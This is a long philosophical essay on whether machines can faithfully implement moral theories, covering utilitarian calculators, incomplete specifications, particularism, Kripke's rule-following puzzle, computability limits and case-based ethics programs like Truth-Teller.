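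Rounding can also affect which acts a program recommends. Suppose one option gives three people a mild pleasure that is not very likely, so it scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2, and the other scores 1.0 − 0.4. Both equal 0.6, so the theory makes both acts equally right. But in the standard arithmetic of most programming languages, the first sum comes out as 0.6000000000000001. A program that did Jeremy's sums this way, without allowing for rounding, would recommend only the first option. That would do no harm in a robot, which has to pick one of the tied acts anyway, but a program that gives advice would present a right act as wrong.

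The argument therefore applies fully only to choices that fill a gap in the chosen theory and also change the verdict. Many of Jeremy's verdicts don't depend on any such choice. Suppose two acts affect the same people with the same likelihoods, and one of them is at least as pleasant for everybody and more pleasant for somebody. That act will get the higher total whatever numbers the programmers assign to the five levels of pleasure, as long as more pleasant levels get higher numbers.

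### Gaps that nobody foresaw

The designers of a moral program can think about the choices they know they are making, but they will miss others, for much the same reason that people who write contracts do. A contract for looking after a house can't cover everything that might happen, because the parties fail to foresee some events and consider others too unlikely to be worth writing down. Economists and lawyers call such contracts incomplete.

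In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest using research on incomplete contracts to understand how to get AI systems to do what people want. They emphasize that economists have long studied what happens when a principal, who sets a task, and an agent, who carries it out, have different aims. Designers who specify what a machine should do are in a position like the principal's, and their specification, like a contract, can fail to cover some situations.

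Suppose the specification for Ada's care robot requires it to maximize the well-being of everyone in the house. Ada is on a video call with her sister, who is recovering from a heart attack, when the robot is about to sound a loud alarm to remind Ada to take a tablet. The program gives the sister no weight because she isn't "in the house", even though its designers never thought about this situation when they chose those words. A human carer with an equally short contract would probably tap Ada on the shoulder instead. If the carer did sound the alarm and a dispute followed, a court could ask what the contract implied about cases it didn't mention.

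In this case the third premise of the critics' argument is false. No programmer judged that the sister's health was unimportant, or made any judgment about her at all. But the program is still unfaithful to utilitarianism, because its specification left out the sister, who counts under that theory. So a program can depart from its theory without expressing anybody's moral view.

Dyoub and colleagues report that the designers of the hospital example wanted their machines to stop and ask people for guidance if the automated reasoning failed. This remedy suits a theorem prover, which may be unable to derive either "permitted" or "forbidden" and can report that. It would not help a program like Jeremy, because a sum always has a value, even when people are missing from it.

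### Caused by designers or justified by them

Critics who say that a program "expresses" its designers' judgments may mean that the designers' choices caused its verdicts, that the verdicts are evidence of what the designers believe, or that only the designers' opinion justifies the verdicts.

Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* gives the most developed version of the causal claim. Johnson argues that computer systems are not moral agents, because they have no mental states and form no intentions to act. But they do have "intentionality" in the sense that their designers set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Whenever someone uses a computer, the designer, the user and the machine all contribute to what happens. Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. The mine works without anyone's help, but it explodes because its designer built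 it to respond to pressure and a soldier put it in the field. Johnson says the same about a program that learns as it breaks into other computers. Even when nobody knows exactly how it does so, it learns as its designers programmed it to.

This seems right, and it is a good reason to hold designers to account. But it doesn't show that a program's output expresses its designers' views. As Johnson points out, neither the designer nor the soldier intended to kill that child. Designers' influence on the output also doesn't make a program unfaithful to a theory. A pocket calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8 because of its engineers' choices, but 56 is the right answer in arithmetic, not the engineers' opinion.

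Research on embedded values, which began with work by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in the 1990s, examines the values that a system promotes or harms across its normal uses. In *Values in technology and disclosive computer ethics*, Brey explains that Friedman and Nissenbaum found three sources of bias in computer systems. Some biases exist before the system does, as when a designer's racial prejudice ends up in software that approves loans. Others come from technical limits, such as a small screen that favours whichever search results appear first. Others emerge when people use a system somewhere its designers didn't expect, as when a cash machine with long written instructions is installed in an area where many people cannot read.

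Brey extends this classification from biases to values in general, and concludes that embedded values need not reflect the designers' values. Software that leaks personal data, for example, harms privacy even if everyone who worked on it cared about privacy. Brey also distinguishes a system's tendency to bring about a value from its ability to symbolize one.

Jeremy's designers, Anderson and colleagues, reject the theory it implements, hedonistic act utilitarianism. They say that most ethicists think the theory conflicts with intuition, since it can permit killing one person to save five, and they regard every theory with a single absolute principle as unacceptable. After Jeremy they built W.D., a program based on W. D. Ross's theory of several duties that can override one another. Anyone who inferred the designers' moral views from Jeremy's verdicts would get them badly wrong. It would take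 experiments, not an argument from premises, to find out whether programmers' own views tend to influence the code when they implement a rule that someone else wrote.

The claim about justification is the one that threatens faithfulness. Suppose Ben asks why the robot took his wife's friends to the concert instead of opening the garden. If the robot answers that the concert produced more total pleasure, it has given the theory's reason. But suppose the answer is that a programmer valued a dog's hour in the garden at half a unit, and nothing in the theory or the evidence supports half a unit rather than two. Then the theory doesn't justify the verdict. Part of the reason came from the programmer, so the program isn't fully faithful.

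The program is less faithful to the theory because its verdict depends on something the theory doesn't supply. That is true whether the programmer chose the number after careful moral reflection, copied it from another project or typed it by accident. The usual slogan, that coded ethics is the designers' ethics, therefore emphasizes the wrong thing. A programmer's moral judgment is only one way to fill the gap, though it may well be the best one available.

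The programmers can fill some gaps with evidence, without making any moral judgment. They could ask a few hundred people what probability they mean by "somewhat likely", and use the average in place of 0.5. But they couldn't learn from any survey of word use how many mild pleasures it takes to outweigh an hour of agony.

### Judges and translators fill gaps too

Those who think a program can carry out a moral theory faithfully can reply that we don't normally call people unfaithful for filling gaps. Suppose a statute requires landlords to give reasonable notice before they enter a flat, and a judge rules that 24 hours is enough. The statute doesn't mention 24 hours, but we still say that the judge applied the statute. Similarly, a translator who turns an English novel into French has to choose between *tu* and *vous* each time a character says "you". Two translators may choose differently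 and both be faithful to the book.

A text can have several faithful translations. A program might likewise be faithful to a theory if it follows the theory on everything the theory settles and makes a reasonable choice about the rest. By this standard, Jeremy could be faithful to hedonistic act utilitarianism with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 or with 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, but a version that averaged over those affected could not.

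However, the two Jeremys sometimes recommend opposite acts, which is a bigger difference than a choice between *tu* and *vous*. That choice changes the tone of a conversation but not usually the plot. If half of the French translations ended with a wedding and half with a funeral, readers would want to know which ending the English had, and they wouldn't be satisfied to hear that it was compatible with both.

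Judges do make choices that decide who wins, so they are the better comparison. But a legal system gives judges the authority to make these choices. They have to give reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and a ruling may bind later courts, in which case 24 hours becomes part of the law. Jeremy's programmers have no such authority over what utilitarianism implies, and their choice of 0.5 does not become part of the theory. A judge also usually settles a question while deciding a particular dispute, whereas a programmer settles it in advance for everyone who uses the program.

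So the reply succeeds against the view that filling a gap is always unfaithful, but it doesn't justify presenting every verdict as the theory's own. Where reasonable ways of filling the gap lead to different verdicts, an honest report from the program would be that the concert is right *if* a dog's pleasure counts for less than 1 unit. A robot that has to act needs a definite verdict, but its makers can still publish the conditions that verdict depends on.

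### Letting users choose the theory

Another reply is that designers can leave these choices to the people who use the machine. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) worked out how to do this in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*. They object that a machine with a single built-in theory will oppose everyone who holds a different one. In their example, an overweight owner asks a "chocobot" for another batch of muffins. An egoist robot bakes them because they will satisfy the owner, while a utilitarian robot refuses because of the healthcare costs to society.

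Rautenbach and Keet's model has three layers. The top layer is a general template for moral theories, with slots for features such as whose interests matter, whether consequences decide what is right, and which principles apply. The middle layer fills in most of the slots to produce a base theory. Rautenbach and Keet do this for utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian divine command theory. In the bottom layer, a person or business fills in the remaining slots to make their own version of the theory. The result is a small file that a machine can read. In one slot, users set how much weight, from 0% to 100%, the machine gives to a request from someone who is drunk.

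This gives users real control over some questions and lets other people inspect their answers. But somebody had to write the template and the base theories. In the utilitarian base theory, only humans count, and users can't change this, so choosing "utilitarianism" from the menu would not give them Bentham's view, which counts animals too. The theory's principles are the five human needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. Users can remove a need, such as love, but they can't add one. With these settings, the robot in the care home would leave the dogs out of its calculation and put on the concert.

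In the divine command theory, by contrast, users may add principles but not remove them. Rautenbach and Keet merged the first four commandments into "blasphemy is wrong" and dropped the last one because it prohibits a desire rather than an action. These simplifications may be sensible, but Rautenbach and Keet made them, not the user who picks the theory from a list.

Rautenbach and Keet's trolley case shows how such choices can decide a verdict. A train will kill five people unless the machine diverts it onto a track where it will kill one worker. On their analysis, divine command theory forbids diverting the train, because that would be killing. They acknowledge that letting the five die might also count as killing, and that philosophers disagree about this, but they considered only direct killing because their project was limited in scope. The verdict therefore came from a practical decision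 about what to leave out, which didn't require anyone to think that the commandment covers only direct killing.

Rautenbach and Keet can reply that their template can be extended. Its top layer already has options for animals, nature and other sentient beings, so someone could add a base theory that counts dogs, and they expect people to model new theories as philosophers invent them. This answers the complaint about Bentham well. But users can choose only among theories that somebody has already modelled, and each model contains its author's answers to the questions the theory left open.

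The file also doesn't specify how a machine should use the drunkenness setting in its reasoning. Rautenbach and Keet leave that to each machine's designer, and they leave conflicts between principles for future work. Two manufacturers could therefore read the same file correctly and build robots that behave differently.

Someone also has to decide which user gets to choose. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects a husband abusing his wife. If the home reasons on behalf of the whole family, it may call the police. If the husband set it up to reason on his behalf, it may protect him by not calling the police.

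## The case that moral judgment cannot be written as rules

Rautenbach and Keet assume that a moral theory can be written into a file once somebody has settled who counts and which principles apply. Some philosophers think this misunderstands morality. On their view, a good person does not work out what to do by applying principles, so a file of principles would leave out the most important part of morality, however carefully it is written.

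People who conclude that moral judgment cannot be written as rules often conflate three largely unrelated arguments. Followers of Aristotle argue that no list of rules captures what a good person knows. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a puzzle about what it is to follow any rule, even "add 2". More recent writers appeal to mathematical limits on what computers can work out, or can work out in time.

### What a kind person knows

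Aristotle thought that generalizations about how to behave hold only for the most part, and that judgment in the end depends on perceiving the particular case. He used this to explain why young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise. Practical wisdom requires experience of particular situations, which takes years to get.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, built an argument on these remarks. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. Being gentle with people's feelings is not enough for this, because sometimes one person's right matters more than whether someone else will be upset. Recognizing these cases takes a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, a sense of everything else that can matter morally.

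McDowell finds it implausible that anyone could write down an adult's moral outlook as a set of general principles. If this sensitivity were knowledge of such principles, each judgment would follow by a short deduction from a principle and a fact about the situation, as in a formal rule-following system. However subtle the code, though, cases will turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

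Suppose Ada is about to leave for a party when she hears that a friend is in trouble and would welcome some company. She goes to her friend. Her concern for her friends and the news she has just heard only partly explain this, because she had also promised the hosts that she would come, and she cares about keeping promises. We also need to explain why she acted on her friend's trouble and not on the promise. A fixed ranking of her concerns would explain it, but McDowell thinks nobody could write one in advance that covers every predicament. In his view, Ada instead has a conception of how to live, which shows in the facts that strike her as important.

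McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When a situation calls for courage, the danger gives the brave person no reason to run away, not even one that is outweighed. If this is right, a program like Jeremy, which adds up pluses and minuses, has the wrong structure even when it gives the right answer.

McDowell offers little evidence that every code must fail, beyond the common experience that codes do. In *The Morality Machine*, Badger describes this happening in a classroom. Badger asked students to rank moral principles and apply the ranking to hard cases, and the students kept demanding to rewrite it for each case. Most eventually accepted a list that put respect for people's autonomy first and minimizing suffering second. Badger took this list to imply that they should divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Some students disliked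 that result and wanted to insert a rule against causing suffering. But suppose the man on the side track can twist his body so that the trolley only cuts off his foot. Badger suspects that many of the students would then divert it after all. The new rule would therefore have to forbid only "significant" suffering, and someone would have to decide whether losing a whole leg is significant.

Badger nevertheless kept the original list. When a rule conflicts with our reaction to a case, we can give up either one. McDowell takes the reaction as evidence against the rule, but a utilitarian will often distrust the reaction because it conflicts with the rule. McDowell's argument therefore has much less force for someone who already holds a theory and is willing to accept its surprising verdicts.

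### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. Opponents of this view are called generalists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy bases particularism on the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact which is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

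Dancy begins with a non-moral example. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Now the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, so it is not just a weak reason for "red" that stronger evidence outweighs.

Dancy gives the example of a boy called Joe who squishes worms for fun. If an act would give someone pleasure, that is usually a reason in its favour. Suppose a program gives an act 1 point for each unit of pleasure and takes off 3 points for each dead worm. If Joe gets 2 units of pleasure from squishing a worm, the act scores 2 − 3 = −1. If he squishes it without enjoying it, the act scores −3. Both scores are negative, but the act he enjoys gets the higher one. Dancy thinks that Joe's enjoyment makes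 the act worse, so no fixed positive weight for pleasure can be right. A hedonistic utilitarian will agree with the program's ranking, because the worm dies in both cases and Joe gets some pleasure in only one of them.

Even if Dancy is right about Joe, a programmer can add one "if" to the rule, so that pleasure is a reason for an act unless it is pleasure in doing harm, in which case it is a reason against. The gleeful act then scores −2 − 3 = −5. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make this kind of reply for the generalists in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They argue that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts for or against an act.

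Particularists therefore need a stronger claim, that the list of conditions never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes one such view to Richard Holton. On this view, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. That would be a serious problem for programmers, since every program is finite, though a finite rule can cover endlessly many cases, as "add 2" does. To rule out a program, the exceptions would also have to be so irregular that no finite rule could describe them, and a few examples like Joe's cannot show that.

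McKeever and Ridge also defend what they call generalism as a regulative ideal, the view that we should aim to find moral principles and reason with them, even though nobody has a complete set yet. *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?* (2015) replies that this view depends on overly controversial assumptions, and that particularism gives a more defensible account of good practical reasoning.

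Even if the generalists are right, that would not be enough for a programmer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a principle can be a useful guide even if people need judgment and sensitivity to apply it. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, insists that particularism has to be more than the view that people should not make moral decisions "mechanically" or "algorithmically". This is a fair complaint about particularists who present a platitude as a discovery. But a machine can only run algorithms, so generalism is of little help to a programmer if it accepts that moral decisions should not be made algorithmically.

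### Killer robots

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability against autonomous weapons in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted an objection that would still apply however good the technology became. The philosopher John Danaher, in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their argument like this:

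1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser focus mostly on the second premise, citing McDowell and Dancy among others. They rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus for the claim that computers could not manage without a code. Dreyfus argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

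Danaher thinks the first premise is weaker than it looks. A machine can learn from a large set of sample cases without anyone writing moral principles for it. Engineers might also one day copy a human brain in silicon, which would not require written principles either.

These objections point to an ambiguity in "codifiable", which could mean either that people can state the principles of morality in a form they understand or that some program would give the right verdicts. McDowell and Dancy argue that people cannot state the principles. But a robot needs only a program, which could consist of millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as principles. The argument is valid only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both plausible.

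In McDowell's account of moral education, a child learns from a few instances, with some talk about why this was the thing to do, and then handles new cases without a formula. McDowell thinks this works because teacher and child share a human nature and a way of life, so they find the same things similar. A machine may not share that nature or way of life, but whether it can learn the same similarities from examples is an empirical question.

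Most particularists and generalists accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So in principle, a gigantic table could match every complete non-moral description of a situation with the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a table would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A robot that looked up its verdicts in the table would always be right, but not for any moral reason.

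Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would object to that robot too. They concede that autonomous weapons might be better than soldiers at identifying targets and reacting in time. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Many people would prefer the machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that just war theory requires those who fight to act for the right reasons. They consider this a strong objection to such weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh. Their reply makes it less important whether moral judgment can be written as rules, because someone could raise the same objection to a machine with a complete and correct moral code.

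### Plus and quus

McDowell expects resistance from people who think a rational practice must have a formula behind it, as arithmetic does. He answers with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to "add 2". The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and insists he is going on in the same way. The numbers up to 1000 fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

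Saul Kripke gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", written ⊕ here:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus (+) and quus (⊕) both give 50 for 20 and 30, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. All the sums you have ever done fit both functions. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus and not quus. You might answer that you were following instructions for counting, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The sceptic concludes that no fact about you determines which function you meant.

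A machine's circuits do not settle which rule it is following, so the puzzle applies to machines too. An eight-bit adder can hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100, it drops the ninth bit and gives 300 − 256 = 44. The same circuit could be getting ordinary addition wrong or correctly following an arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 255, which programmers sometimes want.

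Kripke makes a similar point about breakdowns. When a gear slips or a wire melts, the machine does what its physical state makes it do, and we call the result a malfunction only because the designer intended something else. The machine's physical states do not determine by themselves which rule it follows, so we have to appeal to the designer's intentions. But then the sceptic will ask what makes it true that the designer intended the machine to add, and not to compute some other function that matches addition in every case the designer ever thought about.

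The puzzle extends to moral theories. One could have a theory that agrees with utilitarianism whenever an act affects fewer than a million people but gives no weight to anyone beyond that number. Nobody has typed a million names into Jeremy, so all its past verdicts fit both theories. The code has no line about a million people, but the sceptic will ask what makes the plus sign in the code mean plus.

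If the sceptic is right, no fact makes Jeremy a utilitarian program, but no fact makes Bentham a utilitarian or an accountant's work addition either. So the puzzle cannot show that morality is harder to put into rules than a payroll is. McDowell does not use it to show that, and he does not doubt that people can add. He argues that our confidence in each other's sums rests on shared human responses, not on a mechanism inside us that keeps us following the rule. If so, we should not be suspicious of moral judgment merely because it depends on shared responses and has no formula. This removes one reason to think that morality must have a formula, but gives no reason to think that it has none.

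The puzzle does show that nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether a program is faithful. When the care robot added up the well-being of everyone in the house, that was a bug only because its specification mentioned one user. Similarly, whether a program implements utilitarianism depends partly on what people take "utilitarianism" and the symbols in the code to mean.

### The halting problem

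In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever on that input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, for example looping for ever if the prediction is that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted, so it cannot exist.

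In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies this result to ethics. On Passamonti's account, a moral question is whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and the answer must be consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in time in every situation.

Passamonti's example is a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimize collateral damage and to respect international law. After it selects a strike on an air base, civilians gather near the target and it has to reconsider. If its calculation never finishes, it will carry out the strike without having decided whether to go ahead. Turing's result rules out a "Moral Checking Machine" that could guarantee, for every program, that this will not happen. Passamonti concludes that such a drone is not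 a moral agent.

The argument covers only machines that learn their principles from data. Passamonti leaves open how far it applies to machines with explicit rules, whose behaviour may be more predictable, so it is not a direct objection to the formal systems that logicians build.

Passamonti's argument is not convincing about learning machines either. Turing proved that no single checker can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but it is still possible to prove that some particular programs stop. Jeremy works through a finite list of people and actions, so it always stops. The drone's designers could also add a timer that aborts the mission if the program has no answer within two seconds. The drone strikes by default only because the imagined designers made striking the default. Passamonti could reply that a drone that aborts when time runs out has not really made a decision. But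 a frightened soldier may also freeze, and Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide.

Undecidability also doesn't limit a program that only has to handle a finite set of cases. Passamonti's example of a decidable problem is finding the prime numbers between 1 and 1000. Even the halting problem becomes decidable if we ask it about only ten particular programs, each with a fixed input. Each program either stops or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of answers. One of these lists is correct, and a program that prints it solves the problem, even if we don't know which list that is.

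Suppose a care robot measures three vital signs, each at one of 100 levels, and recognizes ten kinds of situation. It can face 100 × 100 × 100 × 10 = 10 million cases, and a table could hold a verdict for each one. Turing's result on the halting problem doesn't rule out such a table. The designers would still have to find the right verdicts, which may be very hard for other reasons.

### Running out of time

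Passamonti presents this argument as a simpler route to Stenseke's conclusion from complexity theory, but the two arguments reach different conclusions. An undecidable problem has no method that solves every case, whereas an intractable one may have a method that always works but is too slow.

For example, suppose a robot can choose among four actions at each step and compares every possible plan. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-step plans. Checking them all at a million plans a second would take nearly 13 days. Checking all 30-step plans would take more than 36,000 years. Good programs avoid checking every plan, but if Stenseke is right, shortcuts will not always be enough.

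Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, examine what an agent with limited resources has to give up. They define breadth, b, as the number of individuals or groups the agent keeps track of plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead the agent looks. In their simplified model, an agent with a budget B has to satisfy

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where α and β are costs and p is at least 1. Suppose α and β are both 1, p is 2 and the budget is 1,000. With a breadth of 10, the agent can look 9 steps ahead, because 10 + 10 × 81 = 820, while 10 steps would cost 1,010. With a breadth of 40, it can look only 4 steps ahead. The formula leaves out the cost of searching through plans, which in the worst case grows exponentially.

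The example is an online network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. The scores below measure how well each option turns out, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Steps ahead | Extremists only | Connector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

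A program that looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector, because the backlash comes later than that. It picks the worse option even though it has the right values and no bugs. It would also pick the worse option if it saved computation by treating the extremists and the connector as a single group, because it could no longer sanction the extremists alone.

Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that moral theories are different ways of coping with limited resources. In their rough sketch, utilitarians consider many people, deontologists use rules to reduce the number of options, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits and do not look ahead at all. This fits indirect utilitarianism well, but most Kantians would reject it because the model treats every theory as a way of approximating the same total of welfare. A Kantian who refuses to lie does not think of the refusal as a shortcut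 for estimating that total.

The computation required limits how faithful a program can be in practice, especially if it has to calculate consequences before it acts. But people face the same limit, and they can compare far fewer plans than a computer can.

### Programming a false theory

Astronomers can write a program that implements Ptolemy's theory, in which the sun and the planets go round the earth. If they write it correctly, the program will show where the theory puts Mars tonight. The program faithfully implements the theory even though the theory is false.

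The same is true of moral theories. If McDowell is right that nobody can codify morality, then hedonistic act utilitarianism is false, because it is a code. That would be a good reason not to let Jeremy run a hospital, but it wouldn't be a reason to doubt that Jeremy follows the theory faithfully.

Uncodifiability does make it harder to program theories that leave room for judgment, such as Aristotle's ethics and Ross's theory. The Andersons based their program W.D. on Ross's theory. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what we ought to do overall, but W.D. needs a way to resolve conflicts between duties. If its programmers supply a general rule for this, they add something Ross deliberately left out.

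The difficulty also depends on the wording of a theory's principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that apply on purely non-moral grounds, such as the principle of utility, from principles that already contain a moral term, such as "if an action is just then it is morally permissible". A programmer can write the principle about justice in one line, but a robot cannot use it without a way to recognize which actions are just.

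## Encoding decided cases instead of principles

People learn mostly from examples which actions are just, so some researchers have built programs around decided cases instead of principles. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a chapter in a book the Andersons edited, explains that this approach is attractive because abstract principles are hard to apply by formal deduction, and all the main moral theories are hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation.

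### How casuists reason

Casuistry has a bad reputation. Catholic confessors, especially Jesuits, used it most between about 1550 and 1650, and Blaise Pascal then accused them of using it to excuse the sins of the rich. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that only its misuse deserved the criticism. Both had worked in the 1970s with an American commission on research with human subjects, whose members often agreed about particular cases but gave different reasons.

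On Jonsen and Toulmin's account, a casuist starts with paradigm cases, where the right answer is clear. If you borrow a neighbour's axe and she asks for it back, you should return it. This creates a presumption in favour of returning what you borrow, but circumstances can defeat it. If she is drunk and threatening to attack somebody, you should keep the axe for now. In a harder case, she is sober but very angry. A casuist would then ask which clear case this one resembles more in the respects that matter, and the closer the resemblance, the more secure the answer.

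Casuists can use principles, so they don't have to be particularists. They treat a principle like "return what you borrow" as a summary of the easy cases and don't expect it to settle the hard ones.

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, set out a version of the method by the medical ethicist Carson Strong that is almost an algorithm:

1. Identify the principles and professional duties that bear on the situation.
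2. List the possible actions.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each action, find a paradigm case in which it would be justified.
5. Work out which paradigm the new case is closest to.

Suppose Ada, who is thinking clearly, has skipped her heart tablets for two days, which is dangerous, and asks her care robot not to tell Ben. The factors that matter might be whether she is in danger and whether she is thinking clearly. A clear-headed user who skips a vitamin pill is a good paradigm for keeping quiet. A confused user who has swallowed ten tablets at once is a good paradigm for telling. Ada's case matches the vitamin case on clear thinking and the overdose on danger, so the closest paradigm depends on which factor matters more, and the two paradigms can't settle that. A human casuist would use judgment to decide, but a programmer has to define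 "closest" in advance.

### Taking the rulings as given

Lawyers also reason from decided cases, but they can say whose decisions count. According to legal positivism, a rule is law because of its source, such as a vote in parliament, and not because of its merit, so a positivist can consistently call a statute both valid law and wicked.

The most influential positivist, H. L. A. Hart, also explained why valid laws leave some cases undecided. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) discusses his example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or an ambulance on its way to someone with a heart attack. Ordinary words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of unsettled ones, a feature Hart called "open texture". Adding definitions helps only partly, because the words in the definitions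 have fringes too.

Hart thought judges must use discretion in the unsettled cases. For example, if the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, a judge might let in tricycles. But the decision then becomes a precedent. According to Caputo, precedents accumulate around a disputed phrase until people can usually work out where a new case falls.

The phrase "positivist casuistry" has no standard definition, but it is a natural name for casuistry that takes a given body of rules and rulings as authoritative without asking whether they are right. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States produces rulings that suit this approach. Since 1954, its Board of Ethical Review has issued more than 650 opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. A positivist casuist would ask only what the code and the opinions imply, whereas an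 ordinary casuist would use the opinions as evidence about what engineers ought to do.

This is much easier to program than a moral theory. The rules and rulings are written down, and the board can fill any gap with a new opinion. Nobody had the authority to tell Jeremy's programmers how many mild pleasures outweigh an hour of agony.

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) defends a similar approach on moral grounds, arguing that self-driving cars should follow public law rather than anyone's ethical preferences, since people will probably never agree on the ethics of trolley problems and no individual has the authority to settle them for everyone else. Legal duties should also be easier to program, because they concern outward behaviour. A contract, for instance, requires an offer and an acceptance, but it doesn't matter whether people keep it out of honour or fear of a lawsuit. However,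 Wright follows Kant in holding that a law is just only if everyone could possibly consent to it, a test that a strict positivist casuist would not apply.

### Programs that compare cases

McLaren and Ashley's program, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one dilemma, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never done the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old and must decide whether to tell the league.

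The program doesn't read these stories. Its input is a structured description that lists the people affected, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. It then works in four phases:

1. It matches the reasons in the two cases. Both men have a reason of fairness to tell the truth, but only Terry has the reason of setting children an example of honesty.
2. It labels the reasons, for instance as selfish or altruistic, and notes which are stronger. Victor's reason of fairness is stronger than Terry's because a client places more trust in a lawyer than rival teams place in a coach.
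3. It selects the similarities and differences that are worth mentioning.
4. It writes them up in English.

The program gives reasons why either Victor or Terry could have the stronger case for honesty. Victor's client trusts him, but he may tell the truth partly to win goodwill, whereas all of Terry's reasons for honesty are principled and unselfish. When the program compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for a woman's address, it reports that the cases are hard to compare because a life is at stake only in Josh's.

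McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists, including Strong, to grade 22 comparisons from 1 to 10, without telling them that the program had written 20 and people had written 2. The average grades were:

| | Reasonable | Complete | Sensitive to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program (20 texts) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People (2 texts) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts beat one of the human texts on all three measures. This is a respectable result for 1995, but two texts are far too few to represent human performance. The people and the program also compared different pairs of cases. Several of the ethicists complained that the program's comparisons never covered how the answer might change if the facts were different.

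Programmers still had to fill gaps in Truth-Teller. McLaren and Ashley say that one reason is stronger than another if it is more critical *or* it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle *and* no worse on any of them. This rule can be read in two ways. Suppose one reason is more critical, another involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal. If "no worse on any" applies only to the second half of the rule, each reason is stronger than the other. If it applies to the whole rule, only the less critical reason is stronger. Neither result looks intended, though the ambiguity would matter only when the stakes are lower, because the program treats life-and-death differences separately.

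McLaren later built SIROCCO, which helps people analyse new cases in engineering ethics by retrieving relevant principles and past cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) explains the idea behind it. An extensional definition lists the things a word applies to, whereas an ordinary definition states a condition, such as being an unmarried man for "bachelor". McLaren thinks that nobody can define principles like those in a professional code well enough for a machine to apply them deductively. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and over many decisions these links define the principle extensionally.

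For example, suppose a code requires engineers to put public safety first and also to keep their clients' information confidential. An engineer can't tell from the wording alone what to do if she finds dangerous wiring in a block of flats and the owner wants it kept quiet. If the board has ruled that engineers must report such wiring, and cited the principle of public safety, the ruling helps show what that principle means.

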